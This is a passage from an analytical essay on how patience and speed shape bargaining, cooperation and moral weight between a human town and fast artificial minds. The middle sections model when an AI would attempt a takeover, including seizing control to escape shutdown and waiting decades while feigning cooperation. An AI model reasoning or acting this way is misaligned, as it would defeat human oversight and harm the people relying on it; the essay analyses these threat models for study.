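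The result takes only a few lines to derive for firms whose shares stay fixed. A firm with share *m* of a market worth 1 per period expects *m*/(1 − *δ*) from staying in the cartel, where *δ* is its discount factor. If it cheats, it gets 1 once and nothing afterwards, so it stays if its share is at least 1 − *δ*. The cartel holds if these minimum shares add up to no more than the whole market. For two firms, this means their discount factors must average at least one half. Obara and Zincenko's proof also covers shares that change over time.

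Suppose the town and the fast mind both sell water to farmers and agree on a price, and a month passes before either can respond to a price cut. If the fast mind has 2% inborn impatience, its monthly discount factor is 0.19, and it needs at least 81% of the sales to keep to the agreement. The town's factor is 0.998, so in theory it would keep to the agreement for less than 1%. The cartel can hold because the average of the two factors, 0.59, is above one half, although the fast mind would cheat if they split the market equally. If a response took a year, the fast mind's factor would be practically zero, so the average would fall below one half and the cartel would fail, however patient the town was.

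The result depends on being able to divide the market freely. In Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, the payoffs are fixed and every player's discount factor has to pass the threshold, so one player's patience cannot make up for another's impatience. Many norms also have fixed payoffs. For example, a ban on poisoning the reservoir cannot be adjusted to give one side 81% of the protection.

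Side payments help less in the reservoir than in the cartel. A cartel member with a larger share has less to gain by cheating, because the most it can take is the rest of the market. Paying the fast mind to respect its water limit doesn't reduce the amount it could steal, and the fast mind would keep collecting the money until the town noticed. Even if the town handed over its whole gain from cooperating, 2 a year, the longest tolerable lag would rise only from 13 days to about 20. Paying only after each meter reading would work better. The two sides could also trade early gains for later ones. Sugaya (2015), in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs*, identifies such trades as one reason unequal patience can widen the range of possible agreements.

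### A breach that ends the game

Everything so far assumes that the town can still respond after a breach. If, for example, the fast mind took permanent control of the dam, the power supply and the police, the town's threat to stop cooperating would no longer deter it.

Suppose that such an attempt succeeds with probability *q* and brings control worth *W* a year forever, and that failure brings *P* a year forever. Both the attempt and continued cooperation then yield a constant yearly amount, so dividing by the discount rate affects them equally. The attempt is worth making when

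*qW* + (1 − *q*)*P* > *R*.

Patience drops out. With *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the chance of success has to exceed 2/(*W* − 1).

| Yearly value of permanent control (*W*) | Chance of success above which the attempt pays |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | 95% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% |

A mind that would gain little by taking control instead of keeping the agreement would try only if it were almost certain to succeed. A mind that wants as much as it can get may try even at very poor odds, and a faster response deters it only if the response comes early enough to make the attempt fail.

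If the attempt involves an initial loss, patience matters again, and it makes the attempt more attractive. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) describes two rivals who can divide a prize peacefully each year, but each has to keep paying for weapons to maintain its position. Or they can fight, which destroys part of that year's prize but eliminates the loser. The winner then gets the whole prize in every later year and no longer needs weapons. The more the rivals care about later years, the more attractive fighting becomes.

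In one experiment, 72 students played a game in which pairs could split or fight over a prize of 100 points a round. Each player was charged a fee of 30, so splitting gave each of them 20 points a round. If either player chose to fight, another 30 points were destroyed and the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in that round and 100 in any later ones, while the loser got −30 and then nothing. In theory, fighting becomes the better choice once the chance of another round exceeds one third. When there was no further round, students chose to fight 27% of the time, and 51% of pairs settled peacefully. When each round had a 50% chance of being followed by another, students chose to fight 63% of the time and 13% of pairs settled. At a 75% chance, the figures were 66% and 8%. The stakes were small, the players were equals, and fighting did have the higher expected payoff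 in the longer games. Still, making the future matter more, which is the usual advice for encouraging cooperation, led to more fighting when the loser could not retaliate.

How much a mind would sacrifice in an attempt to take control depends on its discount rate. A person who discounts at 2% would accept a one-off loss of up to 50 times the yearly advantage of being in control. The long-range planner would accept up to 10,000 times that advantage, and a fast mind with 2% inborn impatience no more than a twentieth of it. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, one remedy is to reduce what both sides must spend guarding against each other during peace, because they can then be more patient before fighting becomes worthwhile.

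Patience also matters if taking control would remove a danger. Suppose a mind wants nothing beyond the 3 a year it already has, but faces a 5% yearly risk that people will switch it off. Taking control would end that risk, but a failed attempt would get the mind switched off at once. If the mind discounts the future by 2% a year, apart from the shutdown risk, it would need a 29% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. The long-range planner would need only 0.2%. This applies only to a mind whose goals depend on its staying switched on, but such a mind could be dangerous even if it wanted no more than it already had.

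### Whether an AI would wait for decades

In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a hostile AI might wait a very long time before acting. It could first gain people's trust and make itself essential to power grids, finance and healthcare, until resistance was hopeless. Since it might be immortal, the delay would hardly matter to it.

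Under Tannira and Bettencourt's rule for any delayed reward, a mind does better to wait as long as the reward is growing faster than the discount rate. Here the reward is the yearly advantage of breaching over continuing to cooperate, *qW* + (1 − *q*)*P* − *R*, because the mind keeps collecting *R* while it waits. Suppose control is worth 100 a year, and the chance of success is 10% now and rises by one percentage point each year as people become more dependent. All the minds in the table would gain by attacking today, and the rule determines whether they would gain more by waiting.

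| Mind | Discount rate per calendar year, including hazard | Years it waits | Chance of success when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range planner | 0.01% | 90 | 100% |
| Human-speed mind at 2% | 2% | 42 | 52% |
| Planner with a 5% yearly risk of replacement | 5.01% | 12 | 22% |
| Planner with a 20% yearly risk of replacement | 20.01% | 0 | 10% |
| Fast mind with 2% inborn impatience | 2,000% | 0 | 10% |

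Yampolskiy's scenario is therefore possible, but it requires more than an immortal AI. A fast mind with human-like inborn impatience would not wait even a month to raise its chance of success by one percentage point. That chance would also have to keep rising. Growing dependence on the AI raises it, but better defences could lower it. Waiting is also riskier if a rival AI might act first.

The risk of being replaced makes a patient mind act sooner, when it is more likely to fail. In the table, the planner with a 5% risk of replacement has about a 55% chance of lasting the 12 years before its attempt and then a 22% chance of success, so the overall chance of a takeover is about 12%. Without that risk, it would wait 90 years and succeed. But the risk has this effect only if the mind cares about being replaced. If it cares about an outcome and expects its successors to want the same thing, the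 plan can outlast any single version. Until the attempt, a mind that is waiting behaves exactly like one that means to keep its word, so even decades of good conduct would not be enough to tell them apart.

### Lovelock's shared planet

James Lovelock, who proposed the Gaia idea that life on Earth helps to regulate its climate, gave a reason to expect that even a victorious fast mind would hold back. His book *Novacene* (2019) describes self-designing electronic beings, which he called cyborgs, that think far faster than people. In an extract published by Nautilus, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he wrote that people need not fear them because, at least initially, they would depend on the living world to keep the planet cool. Powell (2019), in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, reports that Lovelock put the temperature limit for both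 humans and cyborgs at about 50°C.

Lovelock's argument implies a lower *W* in the condition for a decisive breach. If winning left the planet uninhabitable, control might be worth less than the 3 a year from cooperation, and in that case even certain success would not justify the attempt.

The argument gives a mind more reason to protect the climate than to protect people, because it could need forests and plankton to cool the Earth without needing towns. Lovelock suggested that cyborgs might cool the planet by covering large areas with mirrors. According to Powell, he also expected that they might eventually replace organic life with electronic equivalents, such as trees that grow batteries, and that organic Gaia would probably die. Herbert Girardet, in The Ecologist's *Gaia, cyborgs and the memory industry*, doubts that AI systems would develop any sense of environmental responsibility,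 even out of self-interest, and points to the growing energy demands of data centres. Those demands result more from companies' decisions than from machines' decisions, so they are weak evidence of what an independent mind would choose, though they do show that those who need a cool planet may still heat it.

The shared need also restrains only minds that care about the distant future. Suppose that taking control brings 10 a year for 50 years, after which the damaged planet is worth nothing to anyone. Discounted at each mind's own rate, this is worth as much as a permanent 0.05 a year to the long-range planner, far below the 3 it gets from cooperating. To a human-speed mind with a 2% discount rate, it is worth 6.3 a year, so the attempt would still be worthwhile if the chance of success were above 38%. To a fast mind with 2% inborn impatience, it is worth the full 10, because the loss is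 too far away to matter to it.

Lovelock conceded something similar in Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*. Asked about the ageing Sun eventually overheating the Earth, he said that cyborgs would think at least 10,000 times faster than people, so the wait would seem an eternity to them and they might not worry about it. His argument fits the long-range planner best. That mind would have good reason to spend thousands of years protecting the rivers that feed the reservoir, but the argument gives it no reason to leave any of the water to the town.

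## Dividing the gains when one side can wait longer

An agreement can leave both sides better off and still give one of them almost all of the gain. Suppose the town and an artificial mind could earn a steady yearly income by managing the reservoir together, and nothing from it separately. They must first agree on what percentage each will get. Every month of haggling delays the income for both, but the less patient side minds the delay more.

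### Rubinstein's bargaining model

In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled bargaining as a series of alternating offers. One side proposes a split, and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, some time passes before the side that refused makes the next proposal. The talks can go on forever, and neither side gets anything until they agree.

What a side will accept depends on what it could get by refusing. Let *δ*₁ be the weight the mind gives to a payoff one round later, and *δ*₂ the weight the town gives it. Suppose the mind keeps a share *x* when it makes the offer, and the town keeps *y* when the town makes it. The mind only has to offer the town as much as refusing would be worth to it, so 1 − *x* = *δ*₂*y*. For the same reason, 1 − *y* = *δ*₁*x*. Together these give

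*x* = (1 − *δ*₂)/(1 − *δ*₁*δ*₂),

which Vidal, in *Rubenstein Bargaining Solution*, derives by working backwards from a final round. The two sides agree on the very first offer, so the patient side never actually has to wait. It gets more because both sides know that it could.

Going first brings a small advantage, which disappears as the rounds get shorter. In the limit, each side's share equals the other side's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

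| Mind bargaining with a town that discounts at 2% | Mind's discount rate per calendar year | Mind's share |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range planner | 0.01% | 99.5% |
| Planner with a 5% yearly risk of replacement | 5.01% | 29% |
| Fast mind with a 2% calendar hazard and no inborn impatience | 2% | 50% |
| Fast mind with 2% inborn impatience | 2,000% | 0.1% |

The two fast minds think equally fast, but one gets half and the other gets a thousandth. Speed is not in the formula, and it affects their shares only if a mind grows impatient by its own clock.

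A danger to both sides makes the split more equal, because it adds the same amount to both rates. If there were a 5% chance each year that the dam would fail and end the deal, the planner's share would fall from 99.5% to 58%.

People bargain much less ruthlessly than this. In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) had people bargain in a single session, where each refusal delayed payment by a week for some players and a month for others. The weekly players did better, as the theory predicts, but the effect was under 3.5% of the money, and about half of all opening offers were equal splits. When everyone had to wait an extra week to be paid, the advantage was no longer significant, which suggests that it depended on the chance of getting money at once. Each refusal also carried a 25% chance of ending the talks, a shared danger like the failing dam, so the theory would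 predict a smaller gap here than in the table. Still, if a planner offered the town half a per cent, the town might well refuse, even though the theory predicts that it would accept.

### Where the model fails

Rubinstein's players take turns making offers, but a side that controls who may make them doesn't need patience to do well. If only the fast mind could make offers, the town could only accept or reject each one, and the mind could keep nearly all the gains.

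Speed can also matter if each side needs time to draw up a counteroffer. Suppose the fast mind needs a thousandth of the time the town does. The same algebra then multiplies each side's discount rate by its own delay, so the fast mind with 2% inborn impatience would get half instead of 0.1%, and the one with only a calendar hazard would get 99.9%. This assumes that the town can read and accept an offer instantly. If the town takes as long to read an offer as to write one, the mind loses as much time waiting for an answer as the town loses drafting, and the shares return to those in the table.

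The model also assumes that neither side has an alternative to a deal. In the standard extension, an outside option matters only if it is worth more than the share its holder would get by bargaining, and then the other side has to match it. If a desalination plant would give the town the equivalent of 40% of the income, the planner would have to offer the town 40% rather than 0.5%. The town might never need to build the plant, as long as the planner believed it could.

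Force changes the problem more deeply. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the two sides affect each other's payoffs while they disagree. A mind that ran the pumps could do this by lowering the town's water pressure during the talks. If both sides are patient enough, there can be many possible outcomes instead of one, including some with long and wasteful delays, even though both sides are rational and know everything about each other. The length of the delay depends on what they can do to each other in the meantime, not on how patient they are.

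### Paying the impatient side first

A fixed percentage is a poor way to divide a yearly income between sides with unequal patience. If the town receives 0.5% of the income forever, it gets 0.5% of what the whole stream is worth to it. The planner would be about as happy to give the town all the income for the first 50 years and nothing afterwards, because those years account for only 0.5% of the stream's value to the planner. The same years account for 63% of the stream's value to the town. The two sides' shares can add up to far more than 100% because each side measures value by its own discount rate.

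Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, analysed trades of this kind between any two players with different discount factors. Both can gain if the impatient one takes its payoffs early and the patient one takes them later. Against a fast mind with 2% inborn impatience, the town would be the patient side. A month of the full income would be worth 81% of the whole stream to the mind, but less than 0.2% of it to the town.

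The trade fails at the handover after 50 years, when the town has had all its benefits and has nothing left to gain by keeping its word. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, either side can secure 1 a year by breaking the norm, whatever the other does, so it will break any plan that leaves it with less than that from some date on. Lehrer and Pauzner proved that many trades that both sides would find good enough at the start are unenforceable for this kind of reason, however patient the players are. If both discount rates fell to a tenth of their current values, the equivalent trade would last 500 years instead of 50, and the town would face the same choice at the end. An enforceable trade has to keep giving the impatient side some benefit in the later years.

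*Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors* (Liu, 2024) describes one way cartels can get around this problem. The less patient firms start with the largest market shares and gradually give them up, until only the most patient firm makes any profit. The others still have no reason to cheat, because they announce their prices first and the patient firm can respond before they sell anything. The equivalent at the reservoir would be for the town to announce, before opening the valve, how much water it was going to draw.

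### An experiment with unequal patience

Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested whether people find these trades on their own. In each round of their game, two players could coordinate on giving 6 points to one and 1 to the other, or the reverse. If they failed to coordinate, both got nothing.

The researchers created differences in patience by varying the odds that a player would stay in the game after each round. A player with 90% odds has much more reason to care about later rounds than a player with 30% odds. The computer decided separately whether each player stayed in, and a player's points stopped counting once they were out. Players didn't learn whether they were out until the end of a block of 12 rounds, so both kept playing until then. Each pair could chat before a game but not during it. The 204 participants played ten games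 each, with changing partners, and the figures below come from the last five.

| Odds of continuing | Participants | Games in which the pair took turns | Games in which one player took the 6 points first and the other took them from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 42 | 53% | 19% |
| 90% and 90% | 46 | 91% | 0% |
| 40% and 30% | 56 | 39% | 22% |
| 90% and 30% | 60 | 1% | 93% |

When one player had 90% odds and the other 30%, nearly every pair traded across time. The impatient player usually took the 6 points for the first three rounds, sometimes the first two, and the patient player took them in every round after that. Both did better than they would have by taking turns. When the impatient player goes first for three rounds, that player can expect 8.4 points and the patient player 46.5, compared with 6.9 and 33.7 if they alternate starting with the impatient player.

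Even a small difference in patience helped players agree. When both players had 30% odds, both badly wanted the first payoff, and a tenth of the conversations ended without agreement. With odds of 40% and 30%, fewer than 1% did. The pairs that agreed to take turns mostly let the less patient player go first, so the difference helped them decide who should start.

No player in the 90% and 30% games broke an agreement to trade, but these agreements were unusually easy to keep. After the handover, the impatient player could get 1 point by cooperating and nothing by refusing. This player's points also had only a 2.7% chance of still counting by the fourth round. The experiment shows that people can spot a good trade across time and agree on it in a short chat. It doesn't test the trades that Lehrer and Pauzner found to be unenforceable, in which the side that has already had its benefits would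 gain by backing out.

The town would be in a harder position than the impatient players in the experiment, who had nearly always dropped out before the lean years began. A town that sold everything after year 50 would still have people living in it in year 51. Most of them would have had no say in the deal, and the 63% is its value to the people who signed. The planner could also offer the town a full century of the income and keep everything after that, while giving up only 1% of the stream's value to itself.

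### Who ends up owning the capital

The town's descendants could still live well if the town invested enough of its early income, but its patience also affects how much it saves. In 1928, the mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested that if households differ in their discount rates, the most patient will end up owning all the capital. The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980 for households that can't borrow against their future wages.

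A household saves when the interest rate is above its discount rate and runs down its wealth when the interest rate is below it. As patient households save, capital becomes more plentiful and the interest rate falls until it settles at the discount rate of the most patient household. At that rate, everyone else would rather spend than save.

The process is slow by human standards. Suppose the town and the planner start with equal wealth, earn the same interest, live entirely off their wealth, and value a 1% increase in spending the same whether they are rich or poor. The ratio of the planner's wealth to the town's then grows by 1.99% a year, the difference between their discount rates, whatever the interest rate. The planner would own 88% of the total after a century and 99.9% after 350 years. By contrast, a fast mind with 2% inborn impatience would spend half its wealth in the first 13 days.

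In Becker's version, the other households keep their wages, but wages would protect people only as long as someone wanted to pay for their work. The result also assumes secure property and equal treatment for centuries. A yearly tax of 2% on the planner's wealth, with none on the town's, would stop the planner from pulling ahead.

### When a faster computer makes a player more patient

In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009), speed brings an advantage. A player's payoff shrinks with every step of computation used to choose a move. Two players may be equally impatient by the clock, so that a payoff loses half its value in a second for both. But if one player's computer performs a million operations a second and the other's performs a trillion, the second player loses only a millionth as much per operation. Fortnow and Santhanam therefore describe the player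 with the faster computer as effectively more patient.

In Rubinstein's bargaining model, a mind with no inborn impatience would not get a larger share by running on a faster computer, though the extra speed would let it think far more during each month of talks.

In one of their examples, Alice sends Bob a number, and Bob wins if he can find its prime factors. In standard game theory, Bob always wins, because a perfectly rational player would know the factors. When the model accounts for the computation that factoring requires, Alice can win by choosing a number that takes too long to factor.

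The same reasoning applies to a contract with a trap in it. Suppose finding the trap takes a billion operations. The faster machine needs a thousandth of a second, during which the deal loses 0.07% of its value to that machine. The slower one needs about 17 minutes, by which time the deal is worth almost nothing to it, so it does better to sign without checking. A town in that position could lose more through the wording of the agreement than through the percentage it negotiated.

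### When the slower side wins

Players in Rubinstein's model look ahead. When two sides instead adapt to each other step by step, being slow can be an advantage. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found that when two species help each other, the slower-evolving one is likely to get the larger share of the benefits. Biologists had generally expected the faster-evolving species to do better, an idea called the Red Queen.

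In Bergstrom and Lachmann's game, each side either demands or yields. If one demands and the other yields, the demanding side gets 2 and the yielding side gets 1. If both demand, they get nothing, and if both yield, they get *k* each. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* that the model favours the slower side when *k* is above 1 and the faster side when it is below 1.

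Suppose half of each population yields at the start. Demanding then pays 1 on average, and yielding pays (*k* + 1)/2. If *k* is above 1, yielding pays better, and the faster population learns to yield first. The slower population soon deals mostly with partners who yield, so it learns to demand. If *k* is below 1, the faster population learns to demand first, and the slower one has to yield.

In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, O'Connor (2017) compares this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other has to. The slow population has the same advantage without having planned it.

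The effect depends on the details of the model. Veller and colleagues added chance and mutation and found that the short-run winner often loses in the long run. Generation time, the closest biological equivalent of a mind's speed, made almost no difference in the long run, while the strength of natural selection on each population mattered much more. In *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, Gao, Li and Wang (2015) found that rewards for cooperating, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners could also switch the advantage from one side to the other.

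O'Connor applied the idea to human groups. Members of a minority meet members of the majority much more often than the majority meets them, so they learn how to deal with the other group sooner. In O'Connor's simulations, one person from each group demanded a share of ten units, and both got nothing if their demands added up to more than ten. When the choices were 4, 5 and 6, the minority tended to end up asking for 4. Against a partner who chooses at random, asking for 4 always succeeds, while asking for 5 brings 3.3 on average and 6 brings 2. The minority learned to make the safe demand first, and the majority then learned to take advantage of it.

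When the choices were 2, 5 and 8, the low demand was no longer the best opening, and the minority did slightly better than the majority. Risk aversion reversed this, as did a habit of making high demands of strangers. That habit also strengthened the original effect. With demands of 3, 5 and 7 and a 90% majority, it raised the majority's chance of ending up with the high demand from 20% to about 85%.

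At the reservoir, a fast mind that adjusted at once to whatever the town did might settle into yielding before the council had discussed its position. But the populations in these models react only to what is already happening. A fast mind that understood the game could refuse to adjust, since only the faster side can match the other's pace.

A longer memory also makes a side steadier in bargaining. O'Connor describes a model by the economist Peyton Young in which each group bargains based on past dealings, and the group with the shorter memory gets worse terms because a few unusual demands are enough to change its behaviour. The long-range planner might keep records of every negotiation for centuries. A town whose councillors changed every four years would have to keep equally good records, and read them, to be as steady.

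## Deciding whose time counts

Bargaining strength determines what each side can get from an agreement, but the result may be unfair. To judge whether a rule is fair, the town and the fast mind need a common measure of waiting, harm and benefit. One such measure is clock time, by which both sides wait equally long for thirty days' notice to run out. But the mind lives through decades in that time, and if it can be bored or in pain, those decades may matter to fairness.

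### The subjective-duration principle

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggests without argument that where the length of an experience matters morally in itself, the relevant length is its subjective duration. This depends on how fast the mind's basic processes run, not on how much time seems to have passed. Moving an emulation to a faster computer speeds up all its processes together. A stimulant can make an hour seem longer, but it probably does little to the speed of the brain's basic processes.

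One calendar hour of pain lasts about 42 subjective days for the fast mind. If a technician could relieve only the mind or a person in equally intense pain, the principle would therefore favour relieving the mind.

Bostrom had already applied the idea to desires in *Desire, time and ethical weight* (2006), arguing that a desire has more moral weight the longer someone has held it in subjective time. The fast mind's desires would gain weight much sooner than a person's. A long-range planner running at human speed would get no extra weight for being patient, but if it had wanted to protect the same river for 500 years, its desire would outweigh any equally strong desire of a living person. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that artificial minds might have strong desires and few conscious experiences, so desires could matter a good deal here.

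The usual argument for the principle starts from functionalism, the view that a mind's experience depends on its processes, whatever material they run on. Kalish (2024), in *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, imagines a spell that slows every process in someone's mind. When a friend asks this person a question, the person hears it, thinks and answers in slow motion. If the person's experience kept its old pace, it would run ahead of these processes, and the person would experience the conversation before it happened. Since that is absurd, the experience must slow down too. By the same reasoning, the fast mind goes through a full day of experience in 86 seconds.

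The argument assumes that timing makes no difference to what a process produces. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a challenge to this. Standard models of computation measure time in steps, regardless of how long each one takes, so they don't determine what a mind would feel if paused for a thousand years halfway through an experience. Some philosophers hold that correct timing is part of what a mind computes. If so, an emulation running a thousand times too fast might not have the original's experiences at all.

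Even if experience does speed up, subjective time may not be what matters. To argue that it is, Kalish imagines someone who takes off a headset and learns that their whole life so far was an arcade game lasting a few minutes. Hardly anyone would accept that decades of love and grief counted for only a few minutes. But a player would be just as shaken if the game had merely implanted false memories of those decades, so the shock alone is weak evidence that subjective time matters.

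### Mogensen's case against it

In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Andreas Mogensen accepts that a fast mind might live through more subjective time than a person. He denies that the extra subjective time makes its pain worse than a person's when the two pains are equally intense and last equally long by the clock.

Mogensen first sets aside beliefs about time, since someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. If subjective duration matters, the pain itself must *feel* longer. But the fast mind would not feel time dragging, because its own pace would seem normal to it. We therefore need a theory of felt duration to say that its pain feels longer than a person's, and Mogensen examines two.

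According to one theory, how long an event feels depends on how fast a person is thinking. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour reported that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. On this theory, the student's thoughts sped up, so outside events seemed slow by comparison. Mogensen finds this plausible but sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because thoughts and memories pass more quickly during it. Faster thinking might add dread or draw more attention to the pain, but then the pain would be worse because it was more intense.

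The other theory, which goes back to von Baer, holds that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer when it contains more frames. In a 2023 working paper, Mogensen considers two possible reasons why more frames would make a pain worse.

The first is that finer frames would show peaks that coarser ones average out. Suppose a pain alternates between intensities of 2 and 8, and its badness is the square of its intensity. Coarse frames would average the pain to a steady 5, with a badness of 25, while fine frames would separate the two levels, with an average badness of 34. But this gives no reason to think a steady pain would be worse with finer frames.

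The second is that people may be briefly unconscious between frames without noticing. A faster mind might fit more frames into the gaps and so spend more of each hour in pain. If each frame lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, filling every gap multiplies the pain by 1 + *y*/*x*. If the gaps are as long as the frames, an hour of the fast mind's pain could be at most twice as bad as a person's. For it to be a thousand times as bad, people would have to be conscious for only a thousandth of their waking lives. Even then, the pain would be worse only because it filled more clock time, which is the wrong measure under the principle.

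Mogensen concludes that no known account of felt duration makes the principle plausible, and that these two accounts suggest felt duration doesn't matter in itself. A better account could still exist, and Mogensen challenges anyone who thinks there is one to produce it.

Many people find a thought experiment about simulation more persuasive than any theory. In it, tiny probes record everything in Simone's brain throughout her life, and after her death computers replay the recording, once in under an hour and once over decades. Each replay creates a person who has all of Simone's experiences and can't tell how fast the computer is running. These lives seem to contain equal amounts of joy and suffering.

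Mogensen replies by imagining a mind that has almost no memory and feels a constant pain. In one case the pain lasts one second, and in another it lasts two. Every moment of the shorter pain can be paired with an identical moment of the longer one, yet the longer one is surely worse. So two experiences can match moment for moment and still differ in how bad they are. Every replay also performs the same computation, but this doesn't show that the replays are equally good, because a model that leaves out time can't be used to show that time is irrelevant. And even if the replays were equally good, the explanation might be something deeper that they share, and neither kind of duration might matter in itself.

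### Replies to Mogensen

Kalish rejects the premise that the speed of thought has no bearing on how bad a pain is. People who find the premise obvious are probably imagining racing thoughts. But when the whole world seems to slow down, the part of the mind that perceives has sped up, and Kalish regards that part as the person in pain.

This leads to two ways of adding up well-being. On what Kalish calls the container view, well-being is a quantity in the world that minds contain. The total is ∫*E*(*t*)d*t*, where *E*(*t*) is how good or bad the experience is at clock time *t*. On the subject view, the total depends on how much happens to the one having the experience. It is ∫*E*(*t*)*T*′(*t*)d*t*, where *T*′(*t*) is the mind's speed ratio, so an hour of the fast mind's steady pain counts a thousand times as much as it does on the container view.

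When Kalish put this to Mogensen, Mogensen replied that people might be their feelings as much as their thoughts. Kalish takes the objection seriously and responds with an analogy. A brain running at double speed fires twice as many neurons an hour, and nobody would say that a slow brain does more firing because each firing takes longer. Kalish thinks measuring feelings by the clock is the same mistake. The analogy works if pain is like a flow, with an amount that passes through the mind. If pain is more like the temperature of a room, it is natural to measure how long it stays at that level by the clock. Kalish admits that the argument still feels incomplete.

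Other replies target smaller premises. Kalish credits Michael St. Jules with the point that if frames are instantaneous, they take up no time, so any number could fit into an hour. Twice as many frames would then mean twice as much pain. But a mind with continuous experience would have no separate frames to count, and its pain would still matter.

Jason Schukraft, whose work on animals prompted Mogensen's paper, argued that duration should be treated like intensity. An electric shock matters because of how bad it feels, not because of its voltage, and he suggested that how long a pain feels should likewise matter more than its clock time. Mogensen (2024), in *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, replies that the parallel to voltage is how long a hand touches a hot stove, whereas what matters is how long the burning sensation lasts, which a clock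 can measure.

A reader commenting on the same post questions whether a slow replay of Simone's life contains more pain even when measured in objective time. Lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the pauses between steps without slowing the signals inside it. If nothing is felt during the pauses, the slow replay contains no more pain than the fast one. This would explain the intuition about Simone without the principle. It leaves open how to compare a computer with a brain, whose signals really are slower.

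### Deadlines, sentences, queues, shares and votes

For the fast mind, the two ways of counting give very different results.

| Norm | Counting calendar time | Counting subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty days' notice given to the mind | It experiences 82 years | It gets 43 minutes |
| Four-year prison term | It serves 4,000 subjective years | It is out in 35 hours |
| Queue for pain relief | It has the same priority as a person in equal pain | It goes first, unless treating it takes over 1,000 times as long as treating a person |
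| Equal yearly income | It gets one person's share | It gets 1,000 people's shares |
| Votes in proportion to time lived | It gets one vote | It gets 1,000 votes |

The purpose of a norm can help decide whose time to count. A notice period gives the recipient time to think, so 43 minutes might be fair to the mind while the town still gets its thirty days. But the mind would have to wait out those thirty days whenever it gave notice to the town, and no method of counting would shorten the wait.

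The purposes of a prison term can conflict when the prisoner is a mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human. If a court measures a four-year sentence in calendar time, the mind serves 4,000 subjective years, which is far harsher than any sentence a human could serve. If the court measures it in the mind's subjective time, the sentence protects the public for only 35 hours. The court could instead run the mind at human speed for four years, so that both measures agreed. The mind would then lose 3,996 subjective years that it could otherwise have lived, and whether that is a serious loss again depends on whose time counts.

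If income were shared out by subjective time, a mind could enlarge its claim by buying faster hardware. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) lists speed as one of nine ways a digital mind could become a "super-beneficiary", a being that gets far more well-being than any human from the same resources. The paper shows how digital minds could strain a basic income. If the state paid whoever would benefit most, it might fund a year of life for a digital mind instead of a day for a human. If it paid everyone equally, a rapidly growing population of digital minds could push the payment below what a human needs to survive.

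Calendar counting avoids these problems, but it would be a terrible mistake if the principle were true. A town that treated the fast mind as one patient among many and left it in pain for a year would have let it suffer for a thousand years.

Few people are certain either way. In the 2024 post, Mogensen put the chance that subjective rates make a moral difference among animals at roughly 10–30%, while Schukraft put it at 70%. Even a sceptical town that gave the principle a 10% chance and averaged over the two possibilities would count an hour of the fast mind's pain as about 101 hours of a person's. But this averaging lets the view with the biggest numbers dominate, even when it is unlikely to be right.

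### Compromises

One option is to count welfare by subjective time but give every mind equal political standing. In support of this, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that beings with equal moral status can still deserve different treatment when their interests differ. A fast mind suffers more in an hour of pain, which is a reason to relieve its pain sooner but not to give it more say over local schools. One drawback is that a fast mind's neighbours could vote to ignore its suffering. Another is that a public health budget could go almost entirely to fast minds, even though every mind still has an equal vote.

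Equal votes also protect people better against one fast mind than against many slow ones. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for blurring the difference between one mind whose interests outweigh a human's and a crowd of minds that outweighs humanity by numbers. The difference is crucial for voting because, at Hanson's prices, the fast mind could slow down to human speed and run a thousand copies of itself for about the same money. Under one vote per mind, it would then have a thousand votes instead of one.

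Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes copies of themselves might have to share one vote with the copies. They test such rules by asking whether people would accept them for humans with the same abilities. If people could copy themselves at will, they would probably want this restriction. The test also seems to support treating welfare and votes differently. If a drug let some people experience a thousand years in each calendar year, a humane court would be unlikely to give them ordinary prison terms, but few voters would give them a thousand votes each.

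Another compromise fixes each side's share in advance, so nobody has to decide whose time counts. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and a split of 99.99% for super-beneficiaries and 0.01% for humans. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, the split is 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it could also be more than 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds might create astronomical wealth.

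That depends on growth, because total wealth would have to increase 10,000-fold before 0.01% of it equalled everything humans have today. A reservoir can't grow like that, and 0.01% of a supply for 10,000 people is enough for only one. In a later paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest more generous minimums, including a fantastically good life for everybody and, with less confidence, perhaps a tenth of all accessible resources for present-day humanity.

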